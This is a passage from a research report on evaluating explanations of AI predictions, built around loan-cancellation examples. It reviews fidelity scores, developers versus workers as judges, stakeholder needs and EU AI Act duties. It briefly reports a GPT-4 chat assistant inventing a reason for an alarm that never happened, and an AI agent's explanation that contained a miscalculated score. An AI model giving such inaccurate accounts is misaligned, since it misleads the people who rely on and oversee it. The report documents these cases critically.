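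Now suppose the same model comes with a different explanation, that documents are missing and the customer has not answered two calls. When the researcher completes the documents and changes the record of calls, the predictions are 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71, and fidelity is about 0.01. An officer would probably still prefer this explanation to the first, because it sounds right and suggests something to do.

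Something similar may have happened with the permit log. The outcome there depends on whether one activity follows another, so an explanation that points to the activities looks right. The attention weights in two neural networks gave importance to the activities, but almost none of the predictions changed when Stevens and De Smedt scrambled them. Their measure counts only predictions that switch from one outcome to the other, so it could have missed smaller changes. Even so, this test, which needs no readers, gives a good reason to distrust those explanations.

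### Do better scores help people?

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. The researchers showed 200 people charts of a changing value, each with a highlighted stretch that supposedly determined how an AI had classified the chart. The data and the AI were artificial, so the researchers knew which stretch actually determined the classification and could make the highlighting overlap with it by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each participant saw one level of correctness, practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

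Participants did worse with explanations that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. They did no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance. Seriously wrong explanations therefore hurt understanding, but improving a fairly good explanation may help little.

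These percentages don't translate into scores like 0.41. Baer and colleagues set correctness exactly, whereas a fidelity test only estimates it, and its settings can skew the estimate, so real scores are probably a worse guide than this experiment suggests. They describe earlier work on images by Colin and colleagues, which found no clear link between correctness scores and people's ability to predict a model, and a negative link in some datasets. The methods in that work differed in how complicated their pictures looked, which could explain the result.

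*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven computed measures of counterfactual explanations with the ratings of 167 people. The measures included how many features change and how close the altered case is to real data. Participants rated 85 explanations about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as clarity and plausibility. The measures were generally only weakly related to the ratings, the relationship varied by dataset, and combining the measures did not reliably help.

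This finding warrants caution. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong links. A single method produced all the explanations, and their average ratings were close together, so there was little variation for the measures to predict. A high rating also does not prove a benefit. Still, the study is evidence against using these measures as a substitute for asking people what they think.

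Neither experiment involved people doing their own jobs, and whether a score predicts better decisions by loan officers remains open.

### A screen before the user study

Computed measures take little effort to run, and anyone with the data, the model and the same settings can repeat them. Nauta and colleagues cite the argument that small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could judge. A bank with fifty versions of its loan explanation, too many to show its officers, can discard those that change on every run, are blank or hardly relate to the model, and save the officers' time for the rest.

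The results from Baer and colleagues suggest using the scores to remove bad explanations, not to choose the best one. A difference of 0.01 between LIME and SHAP is no reason to choose one over the other. A strict ranking could remove the most useful explanation. When Sahatova and colleagues grouped steps into segments, fidelity for predicted cancellations fell from 0.83 to 0.77. They believe segments are easier to understand, but they did not test this with readers. A bank that kept only the highest-scoring explanation would not find out whether its loan officers understand segments more easily.

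## Why may developers be poor stand-ins for readers?

A bank that has screened its loan explanations by computer still needs people to judge the ones that remain. The data scientists who developed its model are the easiest to ask, because they already know what a feature attribution is and asking them doesn't take loan officers away from their cases. Researchers also use students, crowd workers and simulated readers as stand-ins, but developers are the most likely to be present when somebody decides that an explanation is good enough. Their judgement helps only if the explanation they choose would also serve the loan officers best.

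### Programmers who design for themselves

Alan Cooper, a software designer, argued in *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum* that much software is hard to use because programmers design it to suit themselves. He thought interaction designers should make the design decisions instead. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) apply this argument to their own field in *Explainable AI*. They think most AI researchers build explanations for themselves, and that letting the people who understand the models best decide what counts as a good explanation will often fail.

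They supported this with a small survey of papers that researchers had suggested at the request of the organisers of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 23 papers listed, Miller and colleagues excluded a review of psychological research and five others they judged off topic, leaving 17. Five of these cited experimental research on how people explain things (four, according to the paper's running text), and only one based its method on such research. Fourteen of the 17 had a method to evaluate, and four of those used data on human behaviour in the evaluation.

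Miller and colleagues call the survey illustrative, and it is indirect evidence at best. In it, researchers rarely consulted psychology or tested their methods on people, as one would expect if they were designing for themselves. But a researcher could ignore psychology and still know the intended readers well. The original paper on LIME, which was among those surveyed, scored zero for its use of social science, although LIME's creators had run several experiments with people, for which Miller and colleagues praise the paper.

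Better evidence comes from interviews that Umang Bhatt and colleagues conducted with people at organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). They found that most explanations in use served machine learning engineers who were debugging a model, not the end users whom the model affected. *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology*, a 2026 review, still describes many methods as intended for developers who want to improve their systems, though the situation may have changed since the interviews. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), Martens, Shmueli and colleagues repeat Cooper's phrase and warn that detail useful to a developer may overwhelm an end user.

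Designing an explanation for engineers is fine if engineers will read it. It becomes a problem when a bank shows loan officers the same explanation and takes the engineers' approval as evidence that it will work for the officers.

### Four differences that can be tested

Developers know more about models than loan officers do. A developer who sees 0.20 beside "missing documents" knows that missing documents account for 0.20 of the difference between this prediction and the average one. An officer might read it as a 20% chance of something. A researcher could find out how much this matters by asking both groups the same questions about what the numbers mean.

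Developers also know less about the work than the people who do it. Someone who knew only the column names in the Dutch loan log could mistake a call about missing papers for a bad sign. A researcher could test this knowledge by planting an impossible detail, such as a customer returning an offer before the bank had sent it, and counting who noticed.

Some evidence of this difference comes from medicine. Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, followed 112 developers and clinicians who were designing an explanation tool together. According to a summary in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026), the developers treated the training data as the source of truth, while the clinicians put the individual patient's circumstances first. The developers also hoped to discover new patterns, while the clinicians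 relied on established medical knowledge.

Developers and readers also want different things from an explanation. A developer who is debugging a model may welcome a strange explanation because it could reveal a fault. The same explanation is a nuisance to a loan officer with a few minutes per application. In Bienefeld and colleagues' study, developers wanted to be able to interpret the model, while clinicians wanted explanations that made clinical sense. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Vasilyeva and colleagues in which people's goals affected how good they thought an explanation was. To separate the effect of goals from that of knowledge, a researcher could tell half of a group of developers to look for faults in the model and the other half to decide what to do about the applicant. If the second half judged the explanations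 much as loan officers do, goals would account for most of the difference between developers and loan officers.

An explanation that makes sense to an expert may still be false, so the clinicians' standard is not simply better than the developers'. For the same reason, a bank that judged explanations by its officers' taste instead of its developers' would be making a different mistake.

Finally, people who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. In an experiment that Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber published in 1989, some participants knew the actual earnings of several companies and had to guess what less informed people had forecast. Their guesses leaned towards the real figures, even though they would have done best to ignore them. Letting the participants trade on their guesses in a market roughly halved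 the error.

In 1990, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table and estimate how many a listener would recognise. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, expected about half, but listeners recognised 3 out of 120.

Pamela Hinds's 1999 experiments are the closest to the developer's situation. She asked people to predict how long novices would need for a complicated task. People with more expertise made worse predictions because they underestimated the difficulty, and Hinds's attempts to correct this had little effect. People with moderate experience may be better judges. None of these experiments involved AI explanations, but the same method would work for them. Developers could predict how many officers will answer each question about an explanation correctly, and the researcher could compare the predictions with the officers' answers.

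The four differences are worth separating because they have different remedies. A week in the loan department would teach a developer something about the work, and clear instructions might change what the developer looks for. The curse of knowledge has no equally simple remedy, and warning people about it may not be enough, so the bank would have to test the explanation on officers.

### Eight experts and three plots

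Rizzi and colleagues compared readers with different backgrounds in a user evaluation (preprint 2022, journal version 2024). They interviewed eight people who research and analyse business processes. Four also had experience with process prediction. This report calls those four the prediction experts and the other four the process experts. The preprint describes the prediction experts' extra expertise as machine learning, while the journal version describes it as predictive process monitoring.

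Each interview took 68 to 109 minutes over a video call. Participants thought aloud as they answered questions about what the plots meant and then made decisions in two invented scenarios. In the medical scenario, a model predicts whether a patient with a fracture will recover quickly, and the participant decides whether to recommend rehabilitation. In the banking scenario, the model predicts whether a request to close an account will go to credit collection, which is slow and expensive, and the participant decides whether the bank should run an optional risk assessment.

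The participants worked with three plots:

- A bar chart gave the SHAP value of each feature for one case at one moment.
- A line chart tracked these values as the case went on.
- A chart of the whole log took a single feature, such as whether a doctor had prescribed rehabilitation, and gave the average outcome and the number of past cases for each of its values.

Rizzi and colleagues report that the prediction experts understood the plots more easily than the process experts did. However, the two groups' ratings for ease of use differed only minimally for the bar chart and the line chart, and slightly more for the chart of the whole log. Both groups also made mistakes. Two process experts read the vertical order of the bars as a ranking by importance, and one prediction expert read it as a timeline, but the order meant nothing. Two prediction experts had trouble seeing that the line chart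 had to be read as a whole.

Some process experts didn't understand the word "correlation" on the bar chart, and one asked, "correlation with respect to what?" Rizzi and colleagues attribute this to a lack of experience with explanation methods. But it was a good question, because the bars showed SHAP values, which are not correlations in the statistical sense. Readers could overlook the label if they knew the method, but not if they took it literally.

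The groups differed more clearly when they had to decide something. The prediction experts were reluctant to recommend anything. One could do "a little bit of diagnostics" but make no recommendations, and others wanted an expert in the field to have the last word. The process experts gave clear recommendations more readily, often drawing on their own knowledge. They were also much faster in their second scenario, whichever scenario that was. The prediction experts examined the plots in more detail and took longer on average.

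Some participants in both groups reached the right decision for the wrong reason. In one medical task, the line chart showed the importance of rehabilitation rising and falling as the case went on. Because it was so unstable, the expected answer was to not recommend rehabilitation. Two process experts and two prediction experts looked only at the last point on the chart and reached this answer by coincidence. In another task, a process expert recommended rehabilitation because it was the only thing the doctor could change, overlooking the option of doing nothing. A study that recorded only decisions would have counted all of these as successes.

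### Was the hesitation a failure?

The process experts used the explanations with less difficulty, but the answer key suggests that the explanations did not work better for them. Rizzi and colleagues list the answers they expected in the appendix to the preprint. In one scenario, a patient is predicted to recover slowly, and the bar chart shows the absence of rehabilitation as a factor in that prediction. Participants were expected to say that the patient does not recover "because rehabilitation has not been prescribed" and to recommend prescribing it. In the banking scenario, they were expected to recommend a risk assessment because its absence is associated with the bad outcome.

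Neither conclusion follows from the chart. As with the invented loan models A and B, a doctor can't learn from SHAP values what the model would predict after rehabilitation, let alone what would happen to the patient. One process expert noticed this gap. The chart gave the absence of rehabilitation a value of −0.15, and the expert asked whether prescribing rehabilitation would change the value to +0.85, which can't be determined from the chart.

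Doctors may also prescribe rehabilitation mainly to patients with less serious fractures, who would recover faster whether or not it helps. The log did not record severity, and two participants from each group said severity could change their decision. The prediction experts' caution, which some process experts shared, was therefore arguably better reasoning than the answer key required.

Rizzi and colleagues suggest that automation bias, in which people trust a computer more than their own judgement, may partly explain why the process experts were more comfortable. If a study judged explanations by how readily people made decisions, this bias would raise the scores. The bank could then prefer an explanation that makes the model seem more reliable than it is.

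But hesitation isn't always the right response for the person handling the case. A loan officer who draws no conclusion from an explanation has in effect decided to leave the application alone. If a call takes five minutes and might save a loan, the officer can reasonably make it on weak evidence. A developer who rejects the explanation because it doesn't prove a cause is applying a standard that may be too strict for a phone call, though about right for a change that affects every future application.

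The study is very limited evidence about developers and workers. Its participants were two kinds of process analyst, all with at least two years of research experience. None took part as a nurse or bank clerk handling the cases, and none had built a model they were judging. The two groups' experience also overlapped, since three of the four process experts had two or three years of experience with process prediction and one prediction expert had only two. With four people in each group, one unusual participant could account for much of any difference between the groups.

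Rizzi and colleagues invented the scenarios partly because, in a real setting, participants' knowledge of the field would have influenced the results. This makes sense for a study of how people read plots, but it removes most of what a nurse or loan officer would bring to the explanation. Rizzi and colleagues do not generalise beyond their participants, and their results show at most that knowing about prediction may change what people are willing to do with an explanation.

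### Do data scientists read explanations correctly?

The case for using developers assumes that they at least understand the explanations they are shown. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* with two common tools. One was SHAP, and the other displays generalised additive models, which are easy to draw because they add up a separate curve for each feature.

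In the first part of one study, 11 data scientists and machine learning researchers at a large technology company explored a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers running the study had built in six problems. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average. This made the predictions jump at 38, but only 4 of the 11 showed any suspicion. One participant wrote of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in their understanding at 5.6 out of 7.

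A survey of 197 people with machine learning experience gave similar results. When asked what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant, 5.6% described them accurately and another 16.4% were partly right. More than half did not understand them at all. For about half the participants, Kaur and colleagues had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they rated the explanations about as reasonable and were no less willing to deploy the model.

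People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, but experience was only weakly correlated with confidence in the explanations (−0.17). These participants had not built the model. A bank's own developers would know their data better, but they might also find it harder to doubt a model they had spent months on.

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without a background in AI. Both groups watched three robots fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots took the same actions, but one gave reasons for them in ordinary language, another described them without giving reasons, and the third displayed the numbers it used to choose them. Participants then judged the robots on qualities such as intelligence and how understandable they were, and ranked them.

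People with and without an AI background both trusted the numbers more than they should have, and those with an AI background did so more. The numbers were estimates of how useful each possible action was. They determined what the robot did but did not show why one action was more useful than another. People with an AI background know that such numbers matter inside a model, which may have made the numbers look more informative to them than they were. If developers and loan officers differ in the same way, developers would overrate an explanation full of figures more than loan officers would.

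The most recent comparison, *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. Ten novices and ten experts tried three explanation methods, including a version of SHAP, in DashAI, a program for building machine learning models without writing code. At least 80% of participants completed each task. The novices were more satisfied with the explanations and more inclined to trust the system, while the experts more often found the explanations incomplete or lacking in detail.

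The difference in satisfaction could be due to chance (p = 0.082, above the usual cutoff of 0.05), and the questions on trust did not form a very reliable scale. Abarca and colleagues also did not test whether the novices' trust was justified. The novices were learning to build models, so they were closer to beginning developers than to loan officers.

These studies suggest that technical knowledge changes how people judge explanations, but not in a consistent direction. People with an AI background were too trusting in the robot experiment, while more experienced readers were more critical in the other two. A bank that asked its developers to rate explanations therefore would not know whether to adjust their ratings up or down to correct for their background.

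### What developers are good for

Some tests need developers. For example, a blank LIME explanation may help a developer find a useless model, but it doesn't help a loan officer. A developer can also test an explanation's fidelity by altering the input and running the model again, or by checking whether the explanation was produced from an outdated version of the model. A loan officer can only say whether the explanation sounds right.

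The prediction experts' requests to Rizzi and colleagues were useful in the same way. They wanted to know how accurate the model was and how the original data were distributed. If the model was no better than guessing, the bank's officers would not need to read any explanations. And when an explanation is meant for debugging, developers are its intended readers rather than stand-ins.

Miller and colleagues accept tests other than experiments with people in some papers, especially while a method is still in development. A few developers can quickly find a mislabelled axis or a missing minus sign in a draft, so there is no need to wait for loan officers to catch such errors.

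A stronger objection is that dividing people into developers and workers may be too crude, because differences within a group can be larger than the difference between groups. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, a participant with two months of experience worried about a jump in the predictions for people in their late thirties, while one with four years saw no warning signs in an explanation whose feature names had been rearranged. In the DashAI study, the experts disagreed among themselves more than the novices did. Loan officers surely vary too, and one with a degree in statistics might read a SHAP chart much as a developer does.

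*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that very few of the participants' characteristics were related to how they used, understood and trusted a system that flags inappropriate comments and explains why. This is a reason not to tailor explanations to every trait a reader might have. The finding is weaker evidence about occupation, since spotting an inappropriate comment requires no professional knowledge.

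Developers and readers can still differ as groups, even if individuals within each group vary widely. If developers are, on average, too impressed by numbers, asking more of them evens out their individual differences but leaves the shared error in place. By asking a hundred developers, the bank would get a very precise estimate of what developers think, but that estimate would still include the error. Schuff and colleagues sensibly conclude from the variety of readers that explanations can be judged fairly within a suitable group, but that the result applies to that group. They add that finer divisions than developers, domain experts and lay users might work better.

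### A direct test

To find out whether developers can stand in for loan officers, a researcher would give both groups the same explanations, applications and questions, and compare which explanations work best for each group. The developers don't have to do as well or as badly as the officers. In this invented example, the figures are the percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Explanation | Developers | Officers, if developers are good stand-ins | Officers, if they are poor ones |
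|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 85 | 60 | 45 |
| Rule | 80 | 55 | 55 |
| Counterfactual | 75 | 50 | 65 |

In the first case, the developers score 25 points higher than the officers on every explanation, but the bank would still choose the right one by asking the developers. The rank correlation between the two groups is 1. In the second case it is −1, and the developers' favourite is the worst choice for the officers, even though the two groups' scores for the counterfactual are only ten points apart. A study that reported only each group's average score would miss this reversal.

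Three explanations are too few for a reliable test, because two groups that ranked them at random would agree completely one time in six. With five explanations, the chance is one in 120. The researcher should also record preferences separately from correct answers. Schuff and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people preferred one decision aid and performed better with another. If that happened here, developers might share the officers' preferences and still choose an explanation that led the officers to worse answers.

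*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) already proposed giving the same explanation to engineers and to people who ride in self-driving cars, and comparing how they perceive it. Ehsan and colleagues came closest to such a comparison when they had people with and without an AI background rank the same three robots. But nobody had to use the explanations to do a job, and the people without an AI background were not experts in anything the robots did. Bienefeld and colleagues included the right professions, developers and clinicians, but studied how they designed a tool together, not whether the same explanations worked best for both.

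None of these studies compares how well workers and the model's developers perform when given the same explanations. Someone may have done so in another field, but a result from radiology would not tell us whether the same is true for loans. A bank that is already testing explanations on its loan officers could make the comparison with little extra work by giving its developers the same questions and asking them beforehand to guess how the officers will do.

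## What do process workers and other stakeholders need from an explanation?

A bank has to know what loan officers need from an explanation before it can test whether they get it. Kubrak (2025) made one of the more detailed attempts to find out in *Towards User-Centered Prescriptive Process Monitoring Systems*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Tartu. The thesis is about systems that go beyond prediction and recommend an action for a running case, such as contacting the customer.

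Kubrak collected the kinds of information that existing tools and methods provide and arranged them in a rough sketch of the screens, using loan applications as an example. In interviews of 14 to 25 minutes, 13 process mining experts said which items were relevant or useful and what was missing. Ten worked in consulting and three in companies that analyse their own processes.

The 13 experts' answers suggested three groups of users. Process workers, whom the thesis calls operational workers, need to know the recommended action, its effect and which case is most urgent. Nine experts thought the effect of a decision was important, and about half wanted the explanation to include how the same recommendation had turned out in the past. Seven thought the details of the calculation were too complex for workers, and about half suggested showing those details only on request. Managers need to know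 who is free and how well each person handles a type of case. Process analysts need a map of the process, the record of past recommendations and the details of the calculation.

None of the experts spoke as a worker. Kubrak chose consultants because they deal with many kinds of users, and lists this choice as a limitation. One expert said workers "don't have any clue" about prediction accuracy. Workers may not know the term, but an officer could still want to know how often the warning is wrong.

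Kubrak then built a tool called Kairos for analysts and managers. It has no separate interface for workers, because their needs overlapped with those of managers and Kubrak left the rest to future work. Twelve analysts, seven of them from the first study, tried the tool on a loan log. Eight managers of loan officers only watched a demonstration, because their banks' privacy and security rules kept them from using it.

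Both groups generally found Kairos useful but wanted changes. The analysts liked the process map and wanted an overview of finished cases before looking at single ones. Six did not at first understand how the tool's three types of recommendation differed, though three of them worked it out after reading the help text and using the tool more. One objected to the label "causal effect" because nobody would know whether a negative effect was good or bad. The managers pointed out that banking rules fix many steps in advance, which leaves little room for recommendations, though some saw a use in sales calls. They also asked how a recommendation related to the applicant, for example to a salary that was too low.

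The evaluation therefore supports the lists for analysts and managers, as far as opinions given after a short interview can, but the list for workers is still what other people think workers need.

### Recipients that are not people

The classification by Fettke and colleagues, from a 2025 research seminar, covers more recipients because it deals with processes that software largely runs by itself.

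| Recipient | Needs according to Kubrak | Needs according to Fettke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Process worker | Recommended action, its effect, most urgent case | Which task to do next, and why |
| Manager | Workload and performance of staff | Monitor performance, react to anomalies, move resources |
| Process analyst | Which recommendations led to better outcomes | Find bottlenecks, improve efficiency, check rules |
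| Customer | Not covered | Understand decisions about them |
| Auditor | Not covered | Trace what happened and check that it was legal |
| The system itself | Not covered | Monitor itself and diagnose faults |
| Connected systems | Not covered | Exchange data with a clear meaning |
| AI agents | Not covered | Act early and work with others |

An explanation sent to a customer database has to be in a fixed format, not in readable sentences. An AI agent may be able to process thousands of lines of another agent's reasoning. If a bank tests an explanation by checking that another program responds to it correctly, the result isn't evidence that an officer could understand it.

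When software carries out the steps and the officer supervises, the officer's question also changes from what to do next to whether to let the software continue. Answering it requires knowing what the software has done, what it will do next, what it may do without permission and how long there is to stop it. Fettke and colleagues include questions of this kind, such as why a process can skip manual review or why it asks for help only after three attempts. Timing also matters more, because an explanation given after the software has sent a rejection can help with an appeal or an audit but cannot prevent the rejection. A supervisor who no longer speaks to customers probably also has less knowledge of their own to compare with the explanation.

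Their worked example happens to show how hard supervision can be. An AI agent scores a company that wants to become a supplier, giving it 3 out of 10 for compliance, 4 for its timeline, 5 for price and 4 for reputation. With weights of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, the total is 4.05, below the threshold of 5, so the agent flags the application. In its explanation, the agent adds that fixing compliance would raise the score to 6.3, but even a perfect 10 for compliance would add only 0.25 × 7 = 1.75, for a total of 5.80. The example is only an illustration, and the practical advice still holds because 5.80 is above the threshold. But the weights are in the agent's instructions and not in the explanation, so a supervisor who saw only the explanation could not have found the error.

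### One loan application, four readers

The loan officer from the earlier example sees a 0.70 chance of cancellation and a list of reasons, with missing documents at the top. To act on it, the officer needs a step that is still possible, such as calling the applicant about a payslip. The officer also needs to know that the call takes about five minutes, and what else they could do in that time. Offering a lower interest rate costs much more, and the officer may not have the authority to do it. An explanation that recommends a step the officer can't take should at least name the person who can.

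The manager can learn little from a single application. Suppose the system flags 60 applications in a week, 45 of them lack the same payslip, and 40 of those came through the website. The manager then has a reason to check whether the web form asks for the payslip clearly. Adding up the SHAP values of the 60 applications would be a poor substitute, because SHAP values describe the model rather than the web form.

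The applicant needs grounds to contest what the bank did. For example, the applicant might have sent the March payslip, but a clerk might have filed it under the wrong number. The officer might then have seen the prediction of 0.70, decided that a call would be pointless and let the application lapse. An explanation that said "We have no payslip from you for March" would reveal the problem, and the applicant could reply with proof of sending it, whereas "Missing documents: +0.20" is too vague for that. The applicant also needs to know what part the prediction played, who made the decision and where to object.

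An auditor who investigates the complaint a year later needs a record of the inputs from that day, the model version, the explanation shown to the officer and what the officer did. Running the explanation method again may not reproduce the original explanation, because the bank may have retrained the model since, and LIME can give different explanations even for the same model and inputs.

### What one row of features leaves out

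Much of what these readers need to know concerns the process around the application. Yaacov and colleagues, for example, represent a case only by the names and order of its activities, so their explanations cannot reflect the time between steps.

According to Fettke and colleagues, one weakness of current explanation methods is that they cannot express the constraints of a process. A counterfactual might suggest making another offer even if the bank's rules allow no more offers or the customer has already signed with a competitor. Fewer options also remain as time passes, so a useful explanation may become useless within days.

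Queues and workload can change the best action even if nothing about the application changes. If the team that checks documents has a ten-day backlog and the offer expires in five days, getting the payslip today won't save the loan unless someone moves the file up the queue. A model that takes one application at a time as input can't account for the backlog unless a developer adds it as a feature.

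Workload also affects which application an officer should open first. Eight of the 13 experts whom Kubrak interviewed wanted the tool to rank cases by the goal of the process, and one said that a case running a day late might still finish on time if somebody picked it up now. A list sorted only by risk could put applications that can no longer be saved at the top. It may be better to call a customer whose application has a 0.55 chance of cancellation than one whose application has a 0.95 chance, if the first is still deciding and the second has already paid for the car another way.

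The last fact may exist only in the officer's memory of a phone call. Logs also tend to record that a step happened but not what it involved. In a later study for the thesis, Kairos recommended amending an insurance settlement, and several analysts asked what exactly to amend. The recommendation contained only the name of the activity, so explaining the model better would not have answered their question. But an explanation could list important facts the model did not have, so that officers know when to give their own knowledge more weight.

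### Finding needs before a test

*How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?* (Chazette, Klünder and colleagues, 2022) draws on a review of 79 papers and interviews with 19 practitioners. It recommends first asking whether an explanation adds any value, since its drawbacks may outweigh its benefits. Fourteen of the practitioners suggested interviews to find out what users need, 11 suggested focus groups or workshops, and 8 suggested observing users. The practitioners were developers, product owners and requirements engineers planning an imaginary self-driving car, so their answers show which methods software teams consider practical but don't establish which work best.

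Observation can reveal needs that people forget to mention. A researcher could sit beside a loan officer for a day and note each time the officer opened another system or asked a colleague something. *How Do Experts Make Sense of Integrated Process Models?* (2025) describes a more elaborate version, in which researchers tracked the eye movements of expert process workers and used the recordings to prompt them to explain what they had been doing. The experts first explored the material broadly and then searched for particular information, changing strategy as their needs changed. They were reading diagrams of processes and rules, not predictions, but the result suggests that researchers shouldn't rely on a single question about what officers need, because the answer may describe only one stage of the task.

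Lists of users' questions help researchers notice gaps, but the number of questions in a category is a poor measure of how much the category matters. Kubrak adapted the XAI Question Bank, which groups questions about an AI system into categories such as "why", "why not", "what if" and performance. Twelve analysts then questioned a chat assistant about one insurance claim in Kairos. 55% of their questions were about the output, such as what a term meant or how many hours a recommendation would save, and 18% were about why the tool recommended something. No analyst asked how accurate the techniques were, although experts in the first study had said analysts would want to know. Kairos already displayed accuracy elsewhere, which may be why nobody asked.

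The assistant, which ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4, gave correct data in only 75% of its answers. When one analyst asked why an alarm had occurred, it gave a reason even though there had been no alarm. A chat assistant can therefore answer whatever readers ask without giving them the explanation they need.

Needs can also be identified before any software exists. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues, 2026), 13 employees of an electricity grid company read step-by-step descriptions of two programs and wrote down whatever needed explaining. Each spent 40 to 50 minutes, and together they listed 153 needs, 105 for a recently introduced grid-design program and 48 for Microsoft Teams, which they used every day. Most concerned the system's behaviour (67) or how to operate it (52), and ten concerned privacy and security.

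A bank could give its officers a description that includes the step "the system marks the application as likely to be cancelled", and they might write questions such as "since when?" or "who else sees this?" Burgath and colleagues did not check whether the same needs came up in actual use. They cite a study of usability problems in which 42% of the types of problem turned up only when experts inspected written descriptions, 34% only when people tried the software, and 24% both ways. If explanation needs are similar, a bank should have people both review the description and try the system.

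### When readers want different things

Officers might fear some of the things managers want from a tool like Kairos. The managers Kubrak interviewed were interested in each employee's processing times, and one would investigate an employee if only about 10% of their applications led to contracts. Kairos can also show whether a worker accepted or discarded a recommendation, which could help an analyst find bad recommendations but also help a manager find disobedient officers.

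Officers who expect the bank to judge them this way have a reason to accept recommendations they disagree with. Acceptance could then rise without the recommendations getting better, and the analyst would lose the evidence of bad recommendations that the bank needs to improve the tool.

Nannini (2024), in *Explainability in Process Mining*, surveyed and held focus groups with practitioners who explain process analyses to clients. The practitioners recommended objective explanations, a diplomatic approach and collaboration with the client. Nannini argues that organisations will accept transparency more readily if it invites people to take part than if it exposes them to punishment. This is plausible, but the practitioners were not the workers under observation, and Nannini notes that researchers have hardly examined the effects on workers.

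Giving people different views of the same record can settle some conflicts. The officer can see two lines while the auditor sees the full record. Fettke and colleagues also warn that explanations may reveal private data or business secrets. For instance, showing an officer similar past applications could expose other customers unless the bank removes identifying details.

Separate screens don't settle disputes over whether the bank should collect the data at all or how it may use them. Before the test, the bank and its officers could agree that managers and analysts will see only team totals, that auditors may open named records for a specific complaint, and that nobody will use the records to rate staff. Officers could also record why they overruled a recommendation, which would protect them and help the analyst. However, totals protect officers less in small teams, and one manager in Kubrak's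 study led only six people.

### Legal duties to explain

The EU's AI Act gives some of these readers legal protection. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for the deployer, here the bank, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, which includes understanding their limits and overriding or stopping them. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets a person affected by certain decisions demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that this right applies even if a human makes the final decision.

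The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14 but left the date for Article 86 unchanged:

| Article | Whom it protects | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The deployer, who has to use the output | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law |
| 14 | People the system could harm, by equipping those who oversee it | The same dates as Article 13 |
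| 86 | The person affected by a decision | 2 August 2026, for most Annex III uses |

It is less clear whether anyone can already rely on Article 86, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use by then, unless their design changes significantly.

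The National Law Review, a legal news site, lists credit assessment and employment among the Annex III uses. A model that estimates whether an applicant can repay a loan would normally be covered, but one that predicts whether the customer will cancel probably would not, because it doesn't assess creditworthiness. The explanation of that prediction on the loan officer's screen may therefore fall outside all three articles. But Annex III also covers AI systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. If the bank adapted its system to rate the loan officers, they could become the affected people and have a right to an explanation.

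## What should be measured when people read an explanation?

Once a bank knows what its loan officers need, it can test whether they like an explanation, whether they understand it, or whether they decide better or faster with it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites a taxonomy by Chromik and Schuessler that calls these levels satisfaction, comprehension and team performance.

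| Level | Sample question for the loan officer | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "This explanation has enough detail for me." Agree or disagree, from 1 to 5 | No answer is wrong |
| Comprehension | "If the documents arrived today, would the predicted chance of 0.70 fall, rise or stay the same, or can't you tell from this list?" | For a SHAP list, the right answer is that you can't tell |
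| Performance | "Would you call this applicant, make another offer or leave the application alone?" | Whether the decision was right, and how long it took |

An officer could rate the explanation 5 out of 5, wrongly answer that the chance would fall by 0.20, and still be right to call.

Questions about trust belong with those about satisfaction, because readers answer both by reporting a feeling. The statement "I understand how this works" also reports a feeling, although it sounds like a measure of comprehension. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations made people feel they understood the model better, but had mixed effects on their tested understanding. Shymanski and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test. A bank using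 such ratings could therefore ask for them again after the comprehension questions.

### What the questionnaires ask

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) contains two questionnaires with very similar content for different people. The goodness checklist is for researchers or domain experts who did not create the explanations. They answer yes or no to seven statements, such as that the explanation is detailed enough, helps them know how to use the system and shows how accurate the system is. The satisfaction scale is for users who have worked with the system. They rate eight statements from 1 to 5, including that the explanation is useful to their goals and lets them judge when to trust the system.

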